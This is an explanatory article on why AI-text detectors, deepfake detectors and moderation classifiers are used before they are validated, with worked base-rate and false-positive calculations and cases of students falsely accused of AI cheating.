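# Why AI-Text Detectors, Deepfake Detectors and Moderation Classifiers Are Deployed Before They Are Validated

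## What does it mean to deploy a classifier before it is validated?

The Australian Catholic University accused a paramedic student of cheating after detection software marked 84 percent of an essay as AI-generated. The student provided dozens of pages of evidence to the contrary, but the university's case depended on that one software report, as Bergin reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (2025). When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting.

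The software in this case was a classifier: a program that sorts items into classes, usually by giving each item a score and comparing it with a cutoff. Institutions use three families of classifier to judge what people write and post. AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. Deepfake detectors estimate whether AI generated or altered an image, video or recording. Moderation classifiers estimate whether a post, image or account breaks a platform's rules or the law. All of them make mistakes, and validating one means measuring its mistakes on the kinds of material, people and decisions it will be used for. Many universities, newsrooms, courts and platforms began to act on scores before anyone had validated the tools for their particular use. Some AI-text detectors have become far more accurate since 2023, so it is important to ask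 separately how accurate a tool was when an institution adopted it, how accurate it is now, and whether anyone has tested it for the use in question.

### From score to flag

Turnitin, the plagiarism-software company whose AI detector the Australian Catholic University used until March 2025, explains in its customer guide how the detector scores an essay. The software discards lists, headings, references, tables and apparent formulas or code, and it does not process English submissions with fewer than 300 words of prose. A model then gives each remaining sentence, read in context, a score between 0 and 1, and sentences above a fixed threshold are labelled "AI". The report shows the percentage of evaluated sentences with that label, but replaces results between 1 and 19 percent with an asterisk because Turnitin wants to avoid false alarms in that range. A result of 84 percent therefore means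 that the detector labelled 84 percent of the evaluated sentences "AI", not that there is an 84 percent probability that AI wrote the essay, much less that the student cheated.

Even careful readers can misinterpret a detector's percentage. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains it as the amount of text that the tool calculates to be at least 98 percent likely to come from AI. Another version of the page states that if the tool reports 40 percent, it is 98 percent confident that 40 percent of the text is AI-generated. That is a different claim, because it applies the 98 percent to the total rather than to the text being counted. And a score of 0.98 on a model's own scale means a 98 percent chance of being right only if somebody has checked the scale against texts of known origin.

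A threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent item that the tool flags, such as a human essay labelled as AI-written. A false negative is an item that the tool should have flagged and did not. Take an invented test on 1,000 essays by students and 1,000 by a language model. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 30 of the students' essays and 900 of the machine's. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent items that it flags, is 3 percent, and its false-negative rate, the share of machine-written essays that it misses, is 10 percent. With the threshold at 0.9 it flags 5 and 700, and the rates become 0.5 and 30 percent. The model is the same in both runs. (Neither rate gives the share of flagged essays that really came from a machine, which depends also on how common such essays are.)

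Setting the threshold is therefore a policy decision, and institutions have chosen differently. Turnitin accepts missing some AI text to keep false positives rare. Meta made the opposite choice early in the 2023 Israel-Gaza conflict, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts from the region, so it missed fewer violations but also removed a lot of content that broke no rule.

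### What the tools look for

Most AI-text detectors follow one of two designs. The simpler one measures how predictable the words are. A language model writes by choosing probable next words, so its text tends to be easier for another language model to predict than human writing is. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a reference model assigns to each word, given the words before it. If the model gives every word a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity is 20. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to compute the perplexity of whole essays and of their sentences, then fed the averages, extremes and percentiles to a statistical classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish AI-generated essays from human ones.

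The other design trains a neural network directly on human and machine texts instead of using hand-picked measures. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a commercial version. Language models write counterparts to the human texts in the training set that closely match their content, which makes it harder for the network to tell the two apart by subject matter. After a first round of training, the developers search for examples that are hard for the network to classify and train on those. Hao's review of the two designs finds that such networks are usually slightly more accurate on material like their training data, but it is hard to inspect how they reach their results, and they may fail sharply on new essay topics, genres or language models. Both designs detect resemblance to machine text, and a person who writes in common, predictable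 phrases can produce text that resembles a machine's without having used one.

The first deepfake detectors looked for traces left by generation or editing. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists poor blending where the face meets the hair, unrealistic teeth and lips, inconsistent lighting, and regular patterns in the image's frequency spectrum caused by the way generators enlarge images. Other detectors look for signs of a real body or camera, such as blinking, gaze, breathing, faint changes in skin colour from blood flow, and the fingerprint a camera model leaves in its pictures. According to *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025), the newest detectors try to trace a fake back to the model that made it. Speech detectors use similar methods. Conventional ones search for synthesis faults, but they often do worse when the method of forgery or the recording conditions are new. For this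 reason, Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, tried to separate real from synthetic speech with 36 measures of breathing, voice and timing.

For moderation classifiers, the right answer is a judgment under a rule, such as whether a post counts as hate speech, rather than a fact, such as whether a photograph came from a camera. Platforms train these classifiers on posts that human reviewers have judged, so the training data includes the reviewers' mistakes and blind spots. A classifier may also capture only part of the rule. Meta's rules allowed uncovered nipples for medical purposes, yet a classifier trained to find nudity removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, even though the picture had "Breast Cancer" written across the top in Portuguese.

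Classification is easy to confuse with matching. Meta's Media Matching Service banks hold images and videos that reviewers have already judged, and software acts on further copies as they appear. When a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, the software correctly matched copies of it and removed them across the platform. Plagiarism checkers also use matching, and they show the source so that anyone can compare the two passages. An AI-text detector has no source to show, as the University of Kentucky stresses in its 2026 advice to teachers. Turnitin computes its similarity score and its AI score independently but shows both in the same report, which arguably gives the newer AI score some of the similarity score's credibility.

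### Acting on the output

A classifier is a governance tool when its output starts, supports or decides an action against a person or their content. At Melbourne, a high score can start an inquiry in which staff may ask the student to explain the essay or supply drafts, but the report alone is not sufficient evidence for an allegation. Meta's systems used a classifier score to decide both to remove a post with footage of a strike in Gaza and to reject the user's appeal, without any human review. A classifier's role in practice can also differ from its official role. The Australian Catholic University told reporters that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the sole evidence, but emails and documents that Bergin describes indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

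The same software can also serve research, where a single error does much less harm. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, over nearly 7,500 applications to an American public policy programme. They found that 56 percent of applicants in the latest cycle had submitted at least one essay that was probably written mostly by AI. The admissions office did not screen applicants with a detector, so no applicant had to answer for a score. A false positive in such a study slightly shifts an estimate, and researchers can bound the error and repeat the analysis with a second tool, as these did. Aggregate figures can still affect applicants, since the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

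### Five levels of evidence

An institution can learn about a classifier's errors from five kinds of evidence, each more directly relevant than the last to the decision it plans to make.

The vendor's own claim is the furthest from validation. Turnitin claims a false-positive rate below 1 percent for documents that score above 20 percent, and before each release it tests the model on more than 700,000 academic papers that predate ChatGPT. The sample is large and sensibly chosen, but Turnitin picked the papers and ran the test itself, and its guide gives one upper limit for all subjects and writers. Some vendors disclose more. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the published description of one version of Pangram's detector, breaks errors down by genre and reports a false-positive rate for poetry about 25 times the rate for academic writing in English. It also lists material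 that is more likely to produce false positives, including bullet-point lists, technical manuals and dense equations. Buyers can learn a good deal from this information, but they can't check it.

A public benchmark, a fixed set of labelled examples on which anyone can score and compare tools, reduces dependence on the seller. But developers can train on the examples once they are public, and Masrour and colleagues advise against trusting a released benchmark as a current measure. Some benchmarks are also small. Pangram's developers report no false positives on 91 essays by non-native writers of English, but a detector that wrongly flags 2% of such essays would still have about a one-in-six chance of flagging none of the 91. The larger worry is distribution shift, a difference between the material used to train or test a tool and the material it is later used on. The detectors in *Why AI-Generated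 Text Detection Fails* (2026) came close to the best known results on two major benchmarks, then failed on other kinds of text and on the output of other language models.

In an independent test, people who do not sell the tool try it on material they choose. This is much better evidence, but it goes out of date. Hao trained a separate detector on essays from each of several OpenAI models and tried each detector on the output of the others. Detectors trained on GPT-4-generation models mostly recognised essays from other models of that generation, but did poorly on essays from two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5. Pooling the training data from all the models fixed the problem. A developer can use that result when retraining a detector, but it does not help a university relying on last year's test.

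An institution can get closer to validating a tool by testing it on its own material. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on three years of essays written before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. It flagged virtually none of them, and the team found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants. Any university with an archive could do the same. Such a check does not measure how much AI writing the tool misses, and it assumes that honest students still write as they did in 2022. Hao adds that validation is easier for proctored tests, which have fixed questions, fixed time and thousands of authentic answers, than for open coursework. Melbourne planned its own tests, but the page announcing them described the detector as already in use. At the time, the university was still seeking details of the model's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of AI-written and of human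 text that it classifies correctly).

The last level is a test of the whole decision procedure, including human review and appeal. Accuracy figures cannot replace it, as a case from England and Wales shows. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which hears student complaints, describes the case in *AI and academic misconduct*. A university's software had flagged an autistic student's essay. The university's panel considered the essay itself and compared it with the student's other work, rather than simply deferring to the software. It gave a mark of zero, and the university rejected an appeal. The adjudicator found that the panel had not properly considered the student's planning notes, had withheld some of the evidence it relied on, and had not given adequate reasons. On reconsideration the university found no misconduct. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism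 appeals over generative AI detection tool*, this was one of six case summaries the adjudicator published on 15 July 2025. To test such a procedure, a university would have to count how many innocent students end up with a penalty, which depends only partly on the detector's error rate.

### Ready for one use, immature for another

A classifier is immature for a use when nobody has shown that its errors are tolerable in that use. It therefore makes little sense to call a detector mature without saying what for. For example, GPTZero looks well suited to estimating how many applicants to one programme used AI, but that does not show that the programme could fairly reject an applicant over one flagged essay.

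Whether a classifier has been validated depends on the material it is used on as much as on its purpose. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested a detector called OSM-Det on social media posts about disasters, where it did no better than chance and flagged more than a third of the genuine posts. A detector's flags can also be more reliable than its failures to flag. In *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a competing detector, Pangram 4 caught only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files, but it wrongly flagged only one human passage. On those results, a journal might have some reason to look into a flagged proof but very little reason to treat an unflagged one as human work.

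The trouble often starts with defining what the institution wants to detect. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) distinguish seven meanings of "AI-generated text". One of them classifies a whole document by its share of AI-written words, so an essay that is 30 percent AI-written counts as AI-generated if the threshold is 20 percent but not if it is 50. A university that permits AI for grammar but not for argument needs a different definition, based on what the student asked the AI to do. Dycke and colleagues recorded every edit and prompt behind more than 350 texts by 99 writers, and found that detectors often do well under particular definitions but not under all of them.

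Brown University tells its teachers that "Detection does not establish misconduct." Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, goes further, arguing that for some purposes no improvement in accuracy would help. He imagines two researchers. One lets a language model build an argument and accepts it unread, while the other works out the same argument in a long critical exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up, and the two texts are identical. A detector that sees only the final text cannot tell the two cases apart, however accurately it identifies who produced the words. The example is contrived, but the argument does not depend on such cases being common. If a rule concerns intellectual work, testing whether a detector can identify who produced the words does not validate it for enforcing that rule.

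A detector's readiness also has to be judged separately for each version. Pangram's developers released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026. Two days later they replaced it with 3.3.1, which changed how the software divides longer documents. On 18 May they released 3.3.2, a correction that they expected to change up to 3 percent of predictions. A university that had finished testing the detector on 14 May would have been using a different version by the following week.

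## How can a low error rate still produce many false accusations?

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written papers it flags. A teacher judging a flagged paper needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged papers that AI wrote. This depends on the false-positive rate and the detection rate (the share of AI-written papers the tool flags), but also on the share of all the papers that AI wrote.

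Suppose that AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, and that a detector has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 85 percent. It flags 850 of the AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 850 of its 940 flags, or 90 percent, are correct. If AI wrote only 200 of the 10,000 essays, the same detector flags 170 of them and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so only 63 percent of its flags are correct.

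With p for the prevalence (the share of essays that AI wrote), d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the calculation is:

positive predictive value = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The ratio of correct to false flags equals p/(1 − p) multiplied by d/f, where p is the share of essays written by AI, d is the share of those essays that the detector flags, and f is the share of human-written essays that it flags. The first factor depends on the mix of essays and the second on the detector. Here d/f is 85, so a flag is as likely to be wrong as right when AI wrote one essay in 86. The formula holds for any classifier. If one post in 1,000 broke a platform's rule, a moderation classifier with the same two rates would be right in about 8 percent of its flags.

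Vendors like to advertise overall accuracy, but that figure hides all this. Northern Illinois University lists detector companies' accuracy claims, which range from 93.8 to 99.98 percent. Turnitin (2024) explains in a white paper why it avoids the measure: if humans wrote 99 of 100 papers, a program that labeled every paper human would be 99 percent accurate but would miss the only one written by AI.

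### Washington State's 1,485 papers

Turnitin's detector analysed 148,547 assessments at Washington State University in autumn 2024. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, the memo telling instructors that the university had dropped the tool, Davis (2026) multiplied that total by a 1 percent false-positive rate and concluded that Turnitin had probably flagged about 1,485 papers wrongly. Northern Illinois University did the same calculation for the whole United States and got 223,500 false flags on 22.35 million first-year essays, but it stated its assumption that humans had written every one. Davis does not state this assumption, but the calculation requires it because a false-positive rate applies only to human-written papers.

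The 1 percent is also the vendor's figure and was not measured at Washington State. Davis attributes a rate of 1 to 2 percent to Turnitin, citing a law library's guide, but Turnitin itself reports a lower rate of 0.51 percent on 719,877 student papers from before 2019.

Redoing the calculation requires a detection rate and a prevalence, the share of papers that are AI-written. Turnitin reports detecting 91 percent of the documents in its standard test set, but only 77 percent of GPT-4 documents and 78 percent of documents reworked by a paraphrasing tool, so 85 percent is a reasonable assumption. Nobody knows the prevalence, and the closest available guide is the number of papers Turnitin flags. Campus Technology's *More than Half of Students Continue to Use AI to Write Papers* (2024) reports that, of more than 200 million papers checked up to March of that year, the detector rated over 22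 million (about 11 percent) as at least 20 percent AI-written and over 6 million (about 3 percent) as at least 80 percent AI-written. These counts include false flags and leave out whatever the detector missed, and prevalence surely varies a lot between courses. The table uses prevalences of 10 and 2 percent, and adds a much lower false-positive rate for comparison.

| Share of papers AI wrote | False-positive rate | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
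|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1,337 | 12,626 | 90% |
| 2% | 1% | 1,456 | 2,525 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 13 | 12,626 | 99.9% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 15 | 2,525 | 99.4% |

If the 1 percent is right, the university's count was not far off. But the multiplication leaves out the correct flags, and without them nobody can say how far to trust a single flag. As cheating spreads, a larger share of flags can be correct while the detector still flags nearly as many honest students every term. If AI wrote 30 percent of the papers, for example, 97 percent of flags would be correct, yet the detector would still flag about 1,040 human papers.

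The share of flags that are correct depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the assumed detection rate. At 2 percent prevalence, raising the detection rate from 77 to 91 percent raises that share only from 61 to 65 percent. With Turnitin's false-positive rate of 0.51 percent, the share is 77 percent, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000, false flags almost disappear. Pangram claims this last rate for its detector, according to a blog post by Andrew Wheeler, who also cites an independent check on legal briefs that found 1 in 800. At 1 in 800, Washington State would have had about 182 false flags in the 2 percent case, with 93 percent of flags correct. Pangram's claim has some outside support on other material. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, almost exactly 1 in 10,000.

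The relevant prevalence is the share of AI-written papers among those run through the tool. If a teacher's suspicions are better than chance, this share is higher when the teacher submits only suspicious essays than when a university screens everything. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers could tell AI essays from human ones moderately well, though much less reliably than commercial detectors.

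### One student, forty papers

Northern Illinois University assumes that a typical first-year student writes ten essays. At that pace, an honest student submits 40 in four years. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the chance that all 40 pass is 0.99^40, or 67 percent, so the student has a 33 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false flag is 0.4 percent.

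This assumes that errors on different papers are independent, but they aren't. The same person writes all 40, with the same vocabulary and habits and often on the same subject, so whatever causes one false flag is likely to cause others. Errors do vary with the material. When the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on human writing, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction. Vocabulary may matter too. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that scores from Pangram and GPTZero rose with the share of long words and academic terms in an abstract. However, they pooled human abstracts with AI rewrites, so the correlation does not establish that such words cause false flags on human work.

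When false flags cluster on certain writers, the total stays the same but fewer students receive them. If 1,000 honest students submit 40 papers each and the average false-positive rate is 1 percent, there will be about 400 false flags. If the errors are independent, about 331 students get at least one. But if the detector flags one in five papers by 50 of the students and none by the other 950, the average rate is still 1 percent, and those 50 students get about eight flags each. A misconduct panel might well read eight flags as a pattern of cheating, when the detector has only repeated the same mistake about the same writer.

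That example is deliberately extreme, and the little data available looks much milder. Isley and colleagues studied applications from 2020, before ChatGPT, each with at least five essays. At its loosest setting, GPTZero flagged 1.4 percent of the essays and 6.4 percent of the applicants. If the errors had been independent, about 6.8 percent of applicants would have been flagged, so the clustering was slight. These figures cover only one programme and one detector, and a student who writes in an unusual way could still face a risk far above the average without changing the totals much.

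### What zero errors prove

Several tests have found no false positives. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, reported a false-positive rate of zero after Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from a public benchmark. However, the absence of false flags in a sample of 200 does not show that the true rate is zero.

If a detector's true rate of flagging human texts is f, the chance that n independent human texts all pass is (1 − f) raised to the power n. If all n do pass, the value of f that makes this chance 5 percent is an upper limit on the rate with 95 percent confidence, because at any higher rate a clean result would be even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small f the logarithm of (1 − f) is close to −f, so the limit is about 3/n, or 1.5 percent for 200 texts. Medicine has used this "rule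 of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn the rule and credits it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 as a warning against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, which puts the upper limit on their false positive rate at 0.6 percent. If 10 percent of Washington State's papers were AI-written, a rate of 0.6 percent would produce about 800 false flags in one term. The real rate is probably much lower, but this test alone can't rule out 0.6 percent. That limit is also somewhat too low, because the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each. If an author's five passages were always either all flagged or all cleared, the test would in effect have 99 items and the limit would be 3 percent. The right limit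 is somewhere between 0.6 and 3 percent.

Showing that a false-flag rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 human texts with no false flags, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The largest test so far with no false flags is reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). Pangram 4.1 flagged none of its 9,687 human documents, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,200. This is strong evidence, though one of the researchers works for Pangram. The limit also covers only English, because the team left out all non-English documents, suspecting that machine translation had touched some of them. The collection contains nearly all of Epoch AI's passages, so adding the two tests together would count those passages twice. The rule of three also assumes that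 the texts are a random sample of whatever the tool will judge, so ten thousand news stories and essays without a false flag would not bound the error rate on, say, nursing students' reflective journals.

### A high score and a second opinion

Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of a text is AI-written, so a report of "98% AI" does not mean the student is 98 percent likely to be guilty. The estimate is also rough. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* describes a test in which the score was often too high for essays with 15 to 40 percent AI text and consistently too low for those with 70 to 100 percent. Even if a detector gave a probability for the whole document, that score alone could not establish how likely it is that AI wrote the essay, because the likelihood also depends on how common AI use is among the essays being checked.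 An essay with a given score is much less likely to be AI-written if it came from a supervised exam hall than if it came from a course where half the class uses ChatGPT. A very high score may still be better evidence than one just above the threshold, but how much better depends on how often human-written papers score that high. Turnitin's published false-positive rate does not show this, because it covers all scores above 20 percent.

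Companies can also confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Turnitin (2023) gave a false-positive rate of about 4 percent for sentences, and explained that of every 100 sentences its detector highlighted, 4 might be human-written. That 4 percent is the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus the positive predictive value. A later Turnitin white paper uses the term correctly, for the share of human-written sentences that the detector highlights, and gives 0.42 percent for the same first-generation model. Turnitin used different documents for the two figures, but anyone who treated them as the same measure would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

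A correct flag can also lead to a false accusation, because using AI is misconduct only if it breaks a rule. Turnitin noted that its counts of AI writing included assignments where teachers had allowed or even required AI.

How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the Washington State example with 2 percent AI-written papers, the first detector makes 2,525 correct flags and 1,456 false ones. If a second detector with the same error rates checks the flagged papers and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms about 2,146 of the correct flags and only 15 of the false ones, so 99 percent of the double flags are correct. If it instead repeats half of the first detector's false flags, it confirms 728 of them, and 75 percent of the double flags are correct, not much better than the 63 percent from one detector.

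Two detectors trained on similar text to spot similar patterns could easily make the same errors. Karr and colleagues found a link between academic vocabulary and both tools' scores, which suggests one way this could happen. High agreement between detectors doesn't show whether they share errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram and GPTZero gave the same verdict on 88 percent of 1,000 news articles, but the researchers had no record of who wrote the articles, so they could not tell whether the shared verdicts were correct.

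Detectors that differ enough can correct each other's mistakes. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an open detector flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 control pages, nearly 8 percent, and Pangram 4 cleared all 1,593. Before treating a second detector's flag as corroboration, a university would want to know how often that detector also flags human papers that the first one wrongly flagged. Measuring this requires a collection of false flags, which becomes harder to assemble as detectors improve. If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human papers, finding 100 false flags would take about a million human papers.

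## How accurate were AI-text detectors when universities adopted them, and how accurate are they now?

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and by January teachers could already choose among several programs advertised as able to recognise its writing. That month, Education Week (2023) carried a warning that such a program could be wrong and that a false accusation might humiliate an honest student. There was very little independent evidence of how accurate the programs were. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) list the earlier tests they found, and only one from 2022 used an AI-text detector. In that test, a tool built for the older model GPT-2 gave 17 of 50 scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT a score below 50 percent.

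OpenAI released its own classifier on 31 January, after what O'Brien and Gecker (2023) called a "weeks-long discussion" in schools and colleges. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the tool caught 26 percent of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones. At those rates, if AI had written one essay in ten, about three in four flags would have been false. OpenAI also warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and should not be the main basis for a decision. The classifier may have done better on ordinary coursework than on the challenge set. The review *AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 study that used ChatGPT's answers to questions from 32 university courses, in which OpenAI's tool missed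 49 percent of the AI answers and GPTZero missed 32 percent. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy".

Turnitin's detector reached far more classrooms. Turnitin (2023) announced on 13 February that the detector, "in its lab", identified 97 percent of text by ChatGPT and GPT-3, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. When the detector launched in early April, eSchool News' *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions* (2023) included the company's explanation that these rates were also based on data from a "controlled lab environment".

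The best-known outside test at that point was The Washington Post's *We tested a new ChatGPT-detector for teachers. It flagged an innocent student* (2023), for which a columnist and five high-school students prepared 16 samples of human, AI-written and mixed text. Turnitin's detector got six entirely right and three wrong, and the columnist gave it partial credit for the other seven. OpenAI's classifier got eight wrong. Sixteen samples are too few to establish an error rate, but the test did show how much Turnitin's detector was still changing. In late January it marked about half of one student's own essay as AI-written. By late March, after Turnitin had made it more cautious, it marked 8 percent of the same essay but missed more of the real AI writing.

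On 4 April Turnitin activated the detector for about 10,700 secondary and higher-education institutions, and the score appeared unless a customer had opted out. About 2 percent had, including most British universities. The head of UCISA, the professional body for their digital staff, told The Washington Post that the universities needed time to check that the tool was accurate and suitable.

Seven weeks later, after the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions, Turnitin reported that real use was "yielding different results from our lab". The company had checked papers that teachers had queried and tested the detector on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT. It found more false positives in documents that scored below 20 percent, and in the first and last few sentences of documents. It therefore put an asterisk beside low scores, changed how it combined the opening and closing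 sentences, and raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300. These corrections were sensible, but teachers had already done most of the spring term's marking.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues published their own comparison in June. Nine academics had prepared 54 texts. People wrote 18 of them, half in English and half in other languages that software then translated. ChatGPT wrote the other 36, and a person or a program then altered half of those. Between March and May, the team ran every text through 14 tools. Turnitin came first with 41 correct verdicts, or 76 percent, and scored 81 percent under the most lenient of three scoring methods. It cleared all 18 human texts and caught 17 of the 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts, so nearly all its errors were altered AI texts that it missed. That is a good result, but by the rule of three, a sample of 18 human texts can't rule out a true false-positive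 rate as high as about 17 percent. Turnitin had also offered the researchers access and knew that the documents were part of a test.

GPTZero did much worse on the same human texts, flagging all or part of nine of the 18, including three of the nine written directly in English. Most of the tools tended instead to mistake AI text for human writing. Content at Scale labelled every human text as human but correctly identified none of the AI texts.

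### The TOEFL essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) did more than any other study to damage the detectors' reputation. It first appeared in April 2023, the month Turnitin launched its detector. The study tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and about 5 percent of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

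Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance, because the sampling error on 91 essays is at most about ten percentage points either way. The comparison group is a more serious weakness. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the others from an American assessment dataset, so the writers differed in age and task as well as first language.

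To test whether plain vocabulary was the cause, the team had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, and the share flagged rose to 56.65 percent. But ChatGPT had rewritten part of each essay, so a flag was no longer simply false, which weakens this evidence. The perplexity scores are more convincing, because the 18 essays that every detector flagged were significantly more predictable than the rest. Among 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries also had lower perplexity, even after the researchers allowed for the papers' review ratings.

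Turnitin objected that the study had not included its detector. Its chief product officer told The Markup (*AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating*, 2023) that the company had also trained the tool on multilingual students' writing. Turnitin later added that all 91 essays had fewer than 150 words, too few for its software to score. It then ran its own comparison, with up to 2,000 texts for each combination of first language and length. For texts of 300 words or more, the false-positive rates for native and non-native writers did not differ significantly, and both were slightly above the company's 1 percent target. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap between the groups was wider, and the rate was significantly above the target.

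Turnitin presented this as a reason for its 300-word minimum. But during its first seven weeks the detector accepted texts from 150 words up, so teachers saw scores for the short pieces on which the company later found more errors and a larger disadvantage for non-native writers. The reassuring part of the result is also limited, since most of the non-native texts were short school-type tasks because Turnitin had no comparable public collection of full-length university papers.

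GPTZero has since reported that its version 5.0 flags none of the same 91 essays, and none of 10,402 other student essays, some by English learners. The first result means little by itself, because the essays have been public since 2023. The second is much stronger evidence, though GPTZero ran the test itself. Pangram, another vendor, concedes that detectors based on perplexity often mistook non-native writing for AI writing, but argues that its own design avoids the problem.

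The 61 percent figure therefore describes seven tools in early 2023, but people still cite it as if it described today's tools. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a blog post for a British higher-education think tank, cites it to support the claim that international students are the group "these tools misread most".

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two independent tests compared the same three commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres: news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on its 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, and on 297 passages that three newer models wrote from a simple prompt. The ranges in the 2025 columns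 run from the best genre to the worst.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, 2025 | AI texts missed, 2025 | Human texts flagged, 2026 | AI texts missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 to 0.8% | 0 to 2% | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 to 2.4% | 0 to 7% | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 0 to 2.2% | 0 to 4.5% | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |

GPTZero has improved greatly since the spring of 2023, when it flagged half of a small set of human texts, but not every detector has. Jabarian and Imas also tested a free detector trained on GPT-2 output, and it wrongly flagged 31 to 78 percent of the human passages, depending on the genre. A detector of the same type had come third in the 2023 comparison by Weber-Wulff and colleagues. A teacher who searches for a free detector today may still find one of this type.

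The 2025 figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy. Jabarian and Imas used the test passages themselves to choose the threshold for each detector and genre that best separated human from AI texts. Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Someone marking essays couldn't set thresholds this way, because it requires already knowing which texts are AI-written. Epoch AI used each detector's default setting, which is what a university would normally see.

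Neither test used student work. Epoch AI's passages came from 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Anyone can download their writing, and a detector's developers may well have trained on it. Originality.ai flagged 10 percent of Epoch AI's fiction passages, but in 2025 it flagged 0.25 percent of the excerpts from English novels published before 2000. The two tests used different material and perhaps different versions of the software, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference.

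The admissions study by Isley and colleagues comes closer to what universities need. Applicants wrote essays of 250 to 500 words about their own plans and backgrounds, and GPTZero at its strictest setting flagged almost none of those written before ChatGPT. The researchers found no higher false-positive rate among applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores, the group for whom the 2023 results were so bad. This is the best evidence so far that one leading detector no longer penalises non-native English writers, at least in one setting. However, applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students. GPTZero also gave the researchers free access, although they repeated their main analysis with Pangram.

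A few other checks on student writing gave similar results. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* (2024) tested GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 application essays from the summer of 2022 and judged the best tools "highly accurate" but not "foolproof". It also cites a study of 160 genuine student assignments, all of which received an AI score of zero. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.9 percent.

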